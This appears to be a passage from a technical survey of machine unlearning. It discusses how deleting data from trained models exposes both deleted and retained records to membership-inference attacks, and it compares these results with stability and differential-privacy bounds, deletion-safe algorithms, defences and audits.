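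The remaining skills may also help a user rebuild the missing one from information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues observed this in models trained on filtered data, and Shilov and colleagues expect it with their method too. But the remaining skills were available before the edit, so this is a way to recover the missing skill rather than an exposure of retained content.

Shilov and colleagues also suggest keeping two versions of a model, one for trusted users that includes the reserved weights and one for everyone else that doesn't. Anyone who obtained both could see exactly which weights the developer had removed, though the fuller version would already give them the capability.

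### Why the two exposures need not trade off

Imprecise edits mainly expose the target, often to someone who has only the edited model. Retraining largely prevents this, but Xue and colleagues found that it can expose retained examples, especially to someone who also has the original model. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that many retained examples became less private after retraining. Retraining doesn't always protect the target from someone with both models, either. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted text using a language model's outputs from before and after exact unlearning.

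It is tempting to treat the two exposures as a fixed amount of leakage that a developer can only move from one group of people to another. Let X be the target, R the retained data and M the edited model. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X, R; M) = I(X; M) + I(R; M | X).

Reducing one term on the right doesn't have to increase the other, because the total on the left isn't fixed. It depends on M, which the editor determines. Suppose X and R are independent coin tosses. An edited model could reveal both (2 bits), either one alone (1 bit) or neither (0 bits). An approximate edit that leaves traces of the removed data and overfits the retained data could expose both.

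The two exposures also have different baselines. The baseline for the target is a model that never contained it, and the baseline for retained content is the original model. An edit that removes only half of the target's traces can therefore leave the retained content no safer than it was before the edit.

When the target data resembles the retained data, exposure of one can rise and fall with exposure of the other. For example, if one identical twin's genome is deleted from a dataset and the other's is kept, a model that reveals the retained genome also reveals almost all of the deleted one.

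## How well stability bounds explain the measurements

Theorists state limits on exposure in terms of ε or total variation, while experimenters report how often an attack is right. A short calculation converts both to the same scale. The experimental results are consistent with the bounds, but the bounds predict little about them because ordinary neural networks are far too unstable.

### Converting attack accuracy into ε

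Suppose a learner satisfies (ε, δ)-DP and an observer tries to tell whether a record was in its training data. Let t be the share of members that the observer identifies, and f the share of non-members that the observer wrongly accepts. The definition of DP applies to the event that the observer answers "member", so t ≤ e^ε f + δ. It also applies to the answer "non-member", so 1 − f ≤ e^ε(1 − t) + δ. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, add the two inequalities and obtain

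t − f ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Balanced accuracy is (1 + t − f)/2, so under pure DP it is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 0.73 for ε = 1. An attack can therefore reach accuracy a only if ε is at least ln(a/(1 − a)). Xue and colleagues reached 0.858 on CIFAR-10 using only a retrained ResNet18, so ε must be at least 1.8. When they also used the original model, they reached 0.939, so ε for the pair must be at least 2.7.

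The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **Neighbouring datasets.** Here ε covers replacing one record with another. If ε covers only adding or removing a record, a replacement can cost 2ε, and the lower limits halve.
- **Equal numbers of members and non-members.** *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) covers other cases. If a share p of the candidates are members, a record that the attack picks out is a member with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)(1 − p)/p). With p = 1% and ε = 1, that is 2.7%.
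- **Independent records.** If every member comes from one hospital, a model that learns the hospital's habits gives away who was in the data, although no single record influenced it much. Humphries and colleagues split datasets into members and non-members by clustering, and found that attacks could then be perfect even on models trained with DP.

The figures of 1.8 and 2.7 are lower limits on how strongly the models depend on a single record, not the models' true ε. Xue and colleagues trained these networks without the noise that DP requires, and such training usually has no finite ε. The limits also depend on the inequality used. Yeom and colleagues' older bound turns the same 0.939 into an ε of only 0.63. With 1,000 test photographs, sampling error could also lower the 2.7 to about 2.5.

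An average over photographs can also hide people who are much more exposed. Pure DP requires t ≤ e^ε f at every false-alarm rate, so each result from Carlini and colleagues implies a minimum ε. Among the 45,000 less exposed photographs, their attack found 0.1% of the members at one false alarm in 10,000, which requires an ε of at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3. After the model was retrained without the most exposed photographs, the attack found 0.6% at the same false-alarm rate, which requires an ε of at least 4.1.

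### Two models and the composition bound

Two releases with guarantees ε₁ and ε₂ have a joint guarantee of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The table lists the smallest ε consistent with each of Xue and colleagues' accuracies.

| Data and network | Original model | Retrained model | Sum | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 3.47 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 1.53 | 1.61 | 3.14 | 2.36 |
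| SVHN, ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.70 | 1.52 |
| SVHN, All-CNN | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

Every pair stays below the sum, but this is a weak check because the composition bound applies to the true values of ε, and the table contains only lower limits. A pair above the sum would have shown that the attacks on single models had underestimated ε, not that the theorem was wrong.

Total variation gives a stricter comparison. For All-CNN on SVHN, the advantage t − f was 0.375 with the original model and 0.392 with the retrained one. If those were the largest possible advantages, and the two outputs were independent once membership is known, no attack on the pair could exceed 1 − (1 − 0.375)(1 − 0.392) = 0.62. The measured advantage was 0.64, which is above this limit but within sampling error. The pair therefore gave about as much advantage as two independent releases could.

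### Why bounds for one record say little about removing 5%

Most stability bounds describe the removal of one record, but Xue and colleagues removed 5% of the training data. By the triangle inequality, which Ullah and colleagues apply to total variation, removing k records has at most k times the effect of removing one. If removing one record changes an output by at most c/n, removing 5% of n records can change it by up to 0.05n × c/n = 0.05c, regardless of the dataset's size. For the support vector machine with λ = 0.01, c is 50, so the bound on the change in loss is 2.5, which is more than the total loss of 1 for a classifier that has learned nothing.

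Large deletions loosen only some of the bounds. If the observer wants to know whether the data include one retained record, the two possible datasets differ only in that record, however many others the company deletes. The limit of 2ρ for two independent releases therefore still holds. A large deletion does loosen the limit on how far the model's predictions move, and Xue and colleagues' attack relies on that movement. A bound of 0.05c on every prediction allows predictions for unseen photographs to move a lot and those for retained ones hardly at all.

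Leakage about a group of deleted records can also accumulate. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) tests what happens when a company deletes one user's records in several requests and certifies each separately. It measures leakage by μ, where the observer's task is as hard as telling a standard bell curve from a copy shifted by μ standard deviations. With two, four and eight requests, the measured μ was 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91, up to 3.1 times the certified level. Leakage grew by a factor of 2.5 from two requests to eight, which is between the doubling expected from independent leaks and the quadrupling expected if the leaks added up directly. This leakage exposes the target, but the same arithmetic applies to any group of related records.

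### How stable deep networks are

The theorem that β shrinks like 1/n requires a convex loss, which rules out deep networks, but their average stability is still easy to measure. Suppose all the photographs are independent draws from one source. The model then classifies a photograph correctly about as often as other training photographs if it was in the training data, and about as often as test photographs if it was left out. The gap between training and test accuracy is therefore how much training on a photograph improves the model's accuracy on that photograph, on average.

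Xue and colleagues' original ResNet18 correctly classified 100% of its CIFAR-10 training photographs and 81.3% of the validation photographs, a gap of 0.19 in error rate. β for the error rate covers the worst case, so it must be at least 0.19. With n = 25,000 training photographs, writing β as c/n would make c about 4,700. The 5% bound would then be over 200, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

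Such a β is useless even for the original purpose of stability theory, predicting error on new data. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025), which derives generalization bounds for the later stages of language-model training, restates the classical guarantee that, except with probability δ, the true error exceeds the training error by at most √((1 + 12nβ)/(2nδ)). With β = 0.19, n = 25,000 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 3.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large non-convex models, because one limit has to hold for every dataset and every test point.

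Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide one record's large effect. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) covers a version of stability that averages the change in output over the choice of removed record. If 9,999 of 10,000 records have no effect on the output and the other changes it by 1, the average change is 0.0001. That record may belong to the kind of unusual person the onion effect is about.

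*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) analyzes how a model's predictions change when one training example is replaced and the model is retrained from the same starting weights. It splits the change in a prediction into the example's initial effect and a drift in how training passes such effects on. Researchers can compute both for a given training run.

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, studies the removal of several examples at once. Each example gets a weight from 0 (full use) to 1 (complete removal), and a Taylor series describes how some output of the model depends on all the weights. Gunn calls the output stable if the terms of the series shrink fast enough. In microgpt, a minimal language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names, the size of the r-th term fell roughly like 2 to the power −r^(3/2), up to a constant in the exponent. Gunn then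 removed the 18 names that contain an "x" and predicted the model's loss on "max". Adding up the separate effects of removing each name did not give an accurate enough prediction, but including higher-order terms did. Gunn did not test how this stability changes with more data or larger models.

Both approaches hold the random seed fixed, whereas independent retraining changes it. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) estimates the probability that an attack recognizes each training example as a member. Many of these probabilities averaged close to 0.5, with a typical standard deviation of 0.143, so retraining with a different batch order could change whether the attack recognizes an example.

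Extra randomness can make a learner look less stable when we compare single predictions. In *Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization* (2026), dropping one example changed a neural network's prediction more as the noise level rose. DP training also adds noise, but it does so to bring the distributions of possible models closer together, and two draws from similar distributions can still be far apart.

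Total variation compares whole distributions, but measuring it for a deep network would mean checking every event an observer could look at. Attacks give only lower limits on it. An attack accuracy of 0.858 means that replacing one photograph changes the distribution of retrained models by at least 0.716, so ρ is at least 0.36. The simple bound for two releases and a replaced record is then at least 1.43, which excludes nothing because total variation never exceeds 1.

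### Do stable learners expose less?

Stability bounds did explain the measurements in the experiments with differentially private (DP) training. Fu and colleagues tested an attack that sorts examples into retained, deleted and unseen, for which guessing gives an F1 score of about 33%. They trained both the original and the retrained model with DP, first at ε = 5 and then at ε = 2. The attack's overall F1 score fell from 62.9% without DP to 34.6% and 33.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.7% to 34.1% and 29.4% on Pythia-70m. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, DP training lowered the attack's score on retained photographs to between 0.49 and 0.54.

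The effect is in the predicted direction, but the bounds don't explain its size. Two models with ε = 5 each have a joint guarantee of only ε = 10, which allows membership inference with more than 99.9% accuracy. Average stability comes closer to explaining the size. In Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 32 points without DP and 1.3 points with ε = 5. But the gap doesn't fully explain the attack's success, since dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap only to 29 points but cut the attack's F1 score to 43.9%.

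Early stopping provides a more gradual test, since a network generally becomes more sensitive to individual training examples the longer it trains. Xue and colleagues' attack on All-CNN with SVHN had an accuracy of 0.627 after 10 passes through the data, 0.741 after 50 and 0.822 after the full 200. Accuracy also rose with the number of passes for the other three combinations of data and network.

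Theory and measurement are much closer when ε is small. In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked records that a company had just added to a model, using proven guarantees from ε = 0.12 to 1.09. When the model was updated only on the new records, the attacks gave lower limits on ε within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the guarantee in several cases. When the update used the whole dataset, every lower limit was zero. The paper prints the formula for converting an attack's precision, p, into a lower limit as p/(1 − p), without the logarithm. The reported limits are too small to have come from that formula, so the error is probably only in the text.

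An attack that finds nothing is only weak evidence of stability. *UNO* (2025) reports almost no sign that unlearning made generative models leak more about membership. Its test used only the model's loss on each example and may have been too crude to detect a change.

### Do more versions expose more?

In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) updated language models 80 times and image classifiers 60 times, adding and removing random examples each time. Their attack uses a model's confidence across the whole series of versions to estimate when each example was in the training data. For Pythia-70m on film-review sentences, the attack's F1 score was 91%, against 78% for an attack that treated each version separately and 58% for one that compared neighbouring versions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on question answering, which they updated 40 times, the F1 scores were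 90%, 66% and 38%.

These comparisons exaggerate the value of extra versions because the three attacks also differ in design. An ideal attacker with two versions could never do worse than one with a single version, but the attack on neighbouring versions did worse than the single-version attack. A cleaner comparison uses the same attack throughout and varies how many consecutive versions it examines at once. Performance rose up to 7 versions for judging individual moments and 11 for whole periods, then fell slightly, but the composition bounds keep growing until they reach their maximum.

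The exact mean shows why the gain from seeing more releases can level off. Someone who knows the record counts can use the means before and after an update to calculate the sum of the records a company has just added. If each batch is independent of the others, earlier and later means contain nothing more about that batch. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) derives the best possible attack on a series of means and proves that it beats any attack on the final mean alone.

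Jagielski and colleagues had earlier tested up to ten updates. On CIFAR-10, their attack identified the exact update in which a record was used 50.8% of the time with two updates and 38.1% with eight. The task gets harder with more updates, and guessing both whether a record was used and in which update would have succeeded 25% of the time with two updates and 6.25% with eight. On a dataset of shopping records, comparing only the first and last models revealed more about whether a record had been used at all than comparing every pair of consecutive models.

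All these studies concern records that enter or leave the data, so they are evidence about the target. None measures how the exposure of a retained record grows with each release over a series of deletions. Only comparisons of one model with two support the prediction for retained data.

### Does fidelity matter only when the learner is unstable?

The lower bound on exposure, g − 2τ, forces a faithful edit to reveal a retained record only if retraining would respond strongly to that record. Testing this would require varying the learner's stability and the editor's fidelity separately. Xue and colleagues came closest by combining DP training with retraining and three approximate methods.

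Without DP, their attack worked better after retraining. With DP, its average accuracy over the four combinations of data and network was 0.521 after retraining and between 0.509 and 0.514 after the approximate methods. The highest accuracy for any one combination, 0.535, came after gradient ascent, an approximate method. With 1,000 test photographs in each case, differences this small could easily be due to chance. So fidelity made no visible difference once the learner was stable, as the theory predicts.

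This is still weak support. When every attack is close to guessing, measured exposure can barely differ between editors. DP also made the models much less accurate, and Xue and colleagues did not report how close each approximate method came to retraining under DP. A better test would use several noise levels, including some at which the attack partly succeeds, and measure the distance from retraining at each level.

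The prediction differs for the target, the deleted records, because fidelity protects them even when the learner is unstable. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) define a game in which an observer of the edited model must tell deleted examples from ones the model was never trained on. They average the observer's advantage over every way of dividing the data, so each example is as likely to be deleted as unseen. A retrained model was trained on neither group, so this average advantage is exactly zero for any attack. No such theorem is possible for retained examples, because the retrained model was trained on them.

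### Which kind of stability could apply to a knowledge edit

A knowledge edit usually has no retrained model to compare it with, but three kinds of stability could still apply.

The original training may also be stable, which would give each document a guarantee. Editing cannot weaken that guarantee if the editor uses only the original weights, the target and public text. But several documents can state the same fact. If k documents do, ρ becomes kρ, which may leave no useful limit for a well-known fact.

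The edit also depends on the text used to estimate C, the matrix that summarizes the preserved keys. In the ROME example, four preserved keys were (1, 0) and one was (0, 1), and the first row of the weight change was (1, 4). Without one of the four common keys, the row becomes (1.25, 3.75). Without the rare key, C has no inverse. An editor that then chose the least disturbing update would use (0, 5), putting the whole change in the second coordinate, where the remaining preserved keys are all zero. Removing the rare key therefore changes the edit most, just as the most exposed photographs were unusual ones. Limiting how much the edit depends on any one piece of this text protects people only if the text is private.

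The last option applies to the model's answers. Suppose that, for every prompt outside the target, the edit changes the probability of any set of answers by at most η. Reading q sampled answers from the edited model then raises an observer's probability of success by at most qη, compared with asking the original model the same questions again. With η = 0.001 and q = 100, that is at most 10 percentage points. η measures fidelity rather than stability, and here greater fidelity means less exposure. The limit does not hold if the observer can read exact probabilities, because even a tiny change is then visible.

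## How edits can be made to reveal less

A curator who retrains an ordinary neural network after every deletion cannot guarantee any privacy to the people whose data remains, because such networks are too unstable. Restricting what a deletion may reveal makes a guarantee possible, but it may reduce accuracy or leave the people who withdraw their data exposed.

### Protecting the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues call an algorithm undeleted-safe if its first release and the deleted values are enough to reproduce everything it publishes later. They express this with a simulator, an imaginary program that never sees the dataset. Let A(D) be the first release from dataset D, and A(D, y₁, …, yᵢ) the release after the curator has handled requests to delete y₁ to yᵢ. The algorithm is k-undeleted-safe if one simulator, Sim, works for every dataset of a given size and every sequence of up to k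 deletions:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k)).

The sign ≈ means the two sides have nearly the same distribution, and total variation or the DP inequality can make "nearly" precise. An attacker could run the simulator without seeing the real releases, so they learn nothing more from those releases about the people whose data remains.

An exact sum passes the test because the simulator can subtract each deleted value from the first release. If the first release is 30 and people who supplied 10 and 4 withdraw, the simulator prints 30, 20 and 16, as the curator does. The exact median of the 23 numbers in the earlier example fails because the simulator receives the same input, a first release of 1 and a deleted value of 1, whether the hidden number is 1/4 or 3/4. The curator's next release is the hidden number, so the simulator is wrong at least half the time for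 at least one of those two values.

The formula assumes that the attacker fixes the deletions in advance. The two adaptive versions also allow for an attacker who knows something about other people's records. If the attacker can take control of new records along the way, the simulator may too, but the set it takes over must have nearly the same distribution as the attacker's. Otherwise the simulator could take over twice as many records and use the extra information to imitate the attacker.

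A contrived example shows how much these differences can matter. A curator holds 1,000 records and publishes nothing at first. After the first deletion, it names one of the remaining 999 at random, and if the next request deletes that record, it publishes the whole dataset. An attacker who fixed both deletions in advance succeeds about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who controls ten records and can choose the order in which to delete them succeeds 0.9% of the time. An attacker who can take control of the named record always succeeds.

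Cohen and colleagues call an algorithm stateless if its first release and the deleted values determine its later releases. Stateless algorithms pass every version of the test. A bulletin board is stateless because anyone who saw the original can work out the later board by crossing out the deleted messages.

The definition does not require an edit to be faithful, so usefulness must be required separately. A curator who publishes the exact median and then ignores all deletion requests is undeleted-safe, even though after k deletions up to k records may lie between the published median and the correct one.

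### Estimating once and subtracting

Cohen and colleagues informally describe how to design algorithms that are both useful and undeleted-safe. The curator finds a set of statistics that determine the answer, estimates them once with differential privacy, and then updates the estimates using only the deleted values.

Suppose five people supply the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the curator adds random noise to the sum. The noise happens to be 7, so the first release is 37. When the person who supplied the 10 withdraws, the curator subtracts 10 and publishes 27, which is again 7 too high.

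Adding fresh noise to every release would protect the others less. An observer who knew the deleted values could add them back and get a new estimate of the original total each time. After 99 deletions, they could average 100 estimates, and the typical error would be a tenth of a single estimate's. If every release uses the same noise, the estimates are all identical, so averaging doesn't help.

The curator's releases are inexact from the start, but they lose no further fidelity with each deletion. Each release on its own has the same distribution as a fresh noisy sum of the remaining data. The releases differ from those produced by independent retraining only in how they are related to each other.

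For the median, the curator can keep a noisy count of the records at each value. In the example with 23 people, the true counts are ten at 0, one at the hidden value 3/4 and twelve at 1. The noisy counts might be 12.1 at 0, −0.5 at 1/4, 0.8 at 3/4 and 11.4 at 1. Half their total is 11.9, and the count at 0 already exceeds that, so the curator publishes 0. Only the hidden record lies between this answer and the true median of 1. After someone with a 1 withdraws, the noisy count at 1 falls to 10.4 and half the total falls to 11.4. The published answer is still 0, and no record now lies between it and the true median.

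If the curator publishes only the median, the first release does not determine the later ones, because they also depend on the noisy counts. Cohen and colleagues allow for this by giving the simulator an extra input, g(D), that describes the additional leakage. If g(D) is empty, the original definition applies, and if it is the whole dataset, every algorithm satisfies the definition. In this example, g(D) can be the noisy counts, which are differentially private.

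The recipe suits models that depend on a modest number of sums, such as a simple spam filter that uses only how often each word appears in spam and in other mail. It doesn't suit ordinary neural network training, where each step computes an average that depends on the results of earlier steps. Retraining after a deletion would therefore require sums that the curator never estimated.

The definition also doesn't protect the first release. It limits only what deletions reveal beyond that release, so a curator who publishes the entire dataset and then crosses out deleted records is undeleted-safe. Cohen and colleagues compare this to secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that hides everything except the agreed result and leaves others to decide whether that result is safe to publish.

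The deleted person is unprotected too. Anyone who sees both noisy sums can compute that person's value, 37 − 27 = 10, and people who stay now may be exposed the same way if they withdraw later. The definition also permits any inference from the deleted values, such as inferring one identical twin's genome from the other's.

### Protecting everyone in a series of releases

Private retroactive algorithms, which Kaplan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, also protect people whose data is deleted. Their releases must be retroactive, meaning they keep no trace of deleted data. The whole series of releases must also be private, meaning that inserting or removing one update, whether an addition or a deletion, changes the probability of any series by at most a factor of e^ε, up to a slack δ.

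Retraining with fresh randomness meets the retroactivity requirement but can fail the privacy requirement. An algorithm that publishes nothing meets both, so, again, meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The running count that Kaplan and colleagues describe, which reuses noise for blocks of time, is called the tree mechanism. With 1,024 time steps, there are eleven levels of blocks, with lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. To publish the count at step 700, the curator splits steps 1 to 700 into blocks of 512, 128, 32, 16, 8 and 4, and adds their six noise values to the true count.

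Suppose someone joins at step 300 and leaves at step 701. Every count from step 300 to step 700 is one higher than it would have been without them. Eleven blocks contain step 300, one at each level, and every release from then on uses exactly one of them. Lowering the noise by 1 in all eleven would therefore hide the arrival, and raising it by 1 in the eleven blocks that contain step 701 would hide the departure. If the privacy loss for one person in a single release is ε₀, this person's privacy loss over the whole series is at most 22ε₀.

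To keep the total at ε = 1, the curator sets ε₀ to 1/22. The usual noise then has a standard deviation of about 31 per block, and the count at step 700 has a typical error of about 76. If the curator instead drew independent noise for all 1,024 releases and added up their privacy losses, the typical error would be about 1,450.

The mechanism also hides the deletion from someone who compares consecutive releases. The count at step 701 uses the same six blocks as before plus a new one of length 1, so the published count changes by −1 plus fresh noise of about 31. With the stateless sum, the same comparison reveals the deleted value exactly. The stateless sum's error doesn't grow with the number of deletions k, but Cohen and colleagues note that protecting the deleted people as well requires error that grows at least as fast as log k.

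Histograms with a huge number of possible categories need another step. If the curator added noise only to categories that had ever been used, a category that someone had joined and left could look different from one nobody had ever joined. Kaplan and colleagues avoid this by publishing exactly zero for every currently empty category. For the others, they add noise as before but publish the result only if it exceeds a threshold, which hides categories with very few people. With 1,024 steps, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, their formula gives a threshold of about 5,770 people. They did not try to optimize the threshold, but a curator with a small dataset might have almost nothing to publish.

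A weaker but more general method works for algorithms with numerical answers. If two histories lead to the same surviving data, the correct answer is the same for both. An accurate private algorithm's answer will be within some error E of the correct one in either case, so adding noise of a few times E can hide which history occurred. This makes individual releases nearly retroactive, but the guarantee weakens roughly with the square root of the number of consecutive releases an observer combines.

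Requiring both properties sometimes rules out the low error that privacy alone allows on easy inputs, as Kaplan and colleagues proved for counting distinct values.

But the difference matters only for very long series of updates. On easy inputs, the error of the algorithm that is private but not retroactive grows with powers of log T, where T is the number of updates. With all constants set to 1, it takes about 10²⁰ updates for the published bound on this error to fall below T^(1/4), the error that a retroactive algorithm needs. Kaplan and colleagues also leave open whether retroactivity ever increases the error on the hardest inputs, where privacy alone already causes large errors.

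### What the tested defences cost

No comparable method exists for deep networks, so researchers have tried general defences against membership inference. DP training brought Xue and colleagues' attack on retained photographs close to chance, but it also cut validation accuracy by 33% to 43%. Whether these figures are relative falls or percentage points, the networks classified only about half of new photographs correctly. Xue and colleagues warn that the defence may make a model unusable.

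Stopping training early gave mixed results. With All-CNN on CIFAR-10, stopping after 10 passes through the data instead of 200 lowered accuracy by about 20 points but reduced the attack's score only from 0.914 to 0.812. On SVHN, the same network's accuracy fell by only 5 points, from 92.8% to 87.7%, and the attacker lost three fifths of its advantage over guessing. Xue and colleagues conclude that it is hard to balance privacy and performance with early stopping, but the trade-off on SVHN may be acceptable.

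Fu and colleagues compared three defences on a small image network that they retrained after deletions: publishing only the predicted label, applying dropout to 95% of the neurons in the fully connected layers, and using differential privacy (DP). The table gives the attack's F1 score on retained data and the network's accuracy on new photographs, both in percent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CINIC-10, attack | CINIC-10, accuracy |
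|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 68.0 | 78.2 | 55.6 |
| Labels only | 61.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 55.6 |
| Dropout | 42.2 | 63.2 | 58.5 | 54.9 |
| DP, ε = 5 | 12.3 | 49.8 | 13.1 | 46.8 |
| DP, ε = 2 | 11.7 | 47.0 | 12.1 | 40.1 |

Guessing among the three groups would score about 33. The scores under DP are even lower, probably because the attack labelled few examples as retained.

Fu and colleagues judge that dropout best balances protection and accuracy. On CINIC-10, it lowered the attack's score by almost 20 points and accuracy by less than one point. The defenses compared similarly on the small language model Pythia-70m. Dropout lowered the attack's overall score from 73.7 to 49.7 and accuracy by 4 points, while DP with ε = 5 brought the attack close to guessing but lowered accuracy by 15 points. However, dropout doesn't guarantee protection, and a different attack might do better against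 it.

Publishing only labels does not reduce accuracy, but it protects least, and perhaps less than the table suggests. In another test by Fu and colleagues on CINIC-10, the attack scored 69.2 overall with labels alone, but 62.5 in the comparison of defences for what appears to be the same setting.

A curator who trains a model with differential privacy must also use it when editing the model. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found that approximate unlearning can weaken the privacy of retained examples even when the original training was differentially private. Many approximate methods train further on the retained data without adding new noise, and the original guarantee does not cover that training.

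### Publishing less often and withholding old versions

A curator can also release fewer versions of the model for observers to compare. Suppose a company receives one deletion request a day for a year, and each release satisfies pure DP with ε = 0.1. Updating the model after every request produces 366 releases, including the original, and the simple sum of their ε values is 36.6. Monthly updates produce 13 releases and a sum of 1.3. Batching also protects the people who leave, because an outsider who compares two exact sums learns only the total for everyone who left that month, unless the outsider already knows all but one of the deleted values. But people wait up to a month for their deletion to take effect.

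Batching doesn't protect against an attack that needs only two versions of the model. Xue and colleagues found their attack effective after a single deletion of 2.5% of the data. Withholding the old model helps, because nearly all of the attack's extra accuracy came from having both versions.

This works for a model that people can use only through a company's servers, and only if the company takes the old version offline. An observer can then carry out the attack only if, before the update, they saved the old model's answers about the records they want to test.

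Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. Anyone who kept the old file can query it forever, read exact probabilities from it and compare every weight with the new version, so restricting outputs to labels doesn't help either. The remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, through differential privacy or edits that don't draw on the retained data. For edited facts, camouflage can hide which subject changed, but it doesn't protect the people or facts that remain.

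### Checking a deletion can expose the people who stay

Withholding the old version of a model makes it harder for people to check that a company has deleted their data. *TAPE* (2025), for example, audits unlearning by analysing the difference between the model before and after. An outside auditor who does this needs access to both versions, and that same access makes attacks on retained data more accurate.

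Comparing the model before and after an edit may still not show whether a record was unlearned. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, point out that different datasets can produce the same model, so a company could unlearn a record without changing the model at all. The editors that Ullah and colleagues designed are exactly faithful but keep the old model most of the time, so an auditor who expected a change would wrongly reject their work. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it ran a particular algorithm, one designed for outside scrutiny.

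An auditor who sees only the edited model can still learn about retained data. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) studies an auditor who knows the deleted records and follows the rules, but is curious about other people's data. The model's owner may cheat by making only a fraction η of the required change. The auditor submits T queries, receives probabilities with noise of standard deviation σ, and decides whether the deletion was complete.

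Let α be the chance that the auditor accepts an incomplete deletion, and α′ the chance that they reject a complete one. Let β be the advantage that the answers give the auditor in telling whether a particular retained record was in the training data. For models whose training has a single best solution, and queries chosen without knowledge of that record, the theorem states that

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′) − error terms, where κ = |ρ|/(1 − η) × ‖g‖/‖G‖.

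Here g is the pull of the retained record on the model's parameters, and G is the combined pull of the deleted records. The alignment ρ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the directions of the two pulls match. The data at risk belong to people who did not request deletion, and the auditor is the one who learns about them.

A stricter audit must detect smaller shortfalls, which requires more precise answers, and these reveal more about individual records. For one record in Tang and colleagues' experiments, κ was 2.96 when the owner made 90% of the change, which implies 0.296 when the owner did nothing. If the auditor makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time, then, leaving the error terms aside, β is at least 0.27 when the audit only has to catch an owner who did nothing, and at least 0.9 when it has to catch one who made only 90% of the change.

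However, the theorem is weaker than it looks. Tang and colleagues state that the error terms vanish as the number of training records n grows while T and σ stay fixed, but the main term vanishes too, because a fixed number of noisy answers reveals less and less about any one record. Both the main term and the largest error term are at most of order ‖g‖√T/(nσ), so the bound may stay at or below zero unless an unspecified constant is small enough.

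The argument is sound for a retained record that affects the model along exactly the same line as the deleted ones. To a first approximation, any query that reveals an incomplete deletion then also reveals that record. For a record that affects the model in an unrelated direction, the theorem does not imply that an auditor needs to see it or that it will leak.

The experiments fit this narrower reading. In a small logistic regression model, most retained records had an alignment near zero, but a few were much more exposed. The exposure fell roughly with the square root of the number of deleted records, so checking one person's request puts others at more risk than checking a large batch. Tang and colleagues also tested neural networks on shopping records and CIFAR-10. With more queries, the audit became more accurate, and the auditor also got better at recognizing retained records. When the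 deleted photographs all came from one class, the remaining photographs of that class were the most exposed.

Adding noise to the answers makes them reveal less, but it also weakens the audit, and the auditor can compensate by asking more questions, so the conflict remains. A cryptographic proof that the company ran the right procedure could replace most queries. But Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a dishonest model owner forged a training record by using retained examples to imitate the deleted ones.

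The company can also run the check itself. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) measure how much less likely the words of an answer have become, on average, since the edit. If an unlearning method leaves too little difference between deleted and retained data, they train the model further until the deleted answers reach a set margin. At the margin they use, each word of a deleted answer is typically about 400 times less likely than before the edit.

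Outsiders could easily notice such a large gap, so the deployed system hides it. The original model drafts each answer, and the system compares the two models' probabilities for it. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the rejected words. In tests with eleven unlearning methods, this made deleted data about as hard to recognize as after retraining. But the person who asked for deletion has to trust the company's own measurement. The original model also stays in use behind the filter, so anyone who broke into the company's servers could still extract the deleted data from it.
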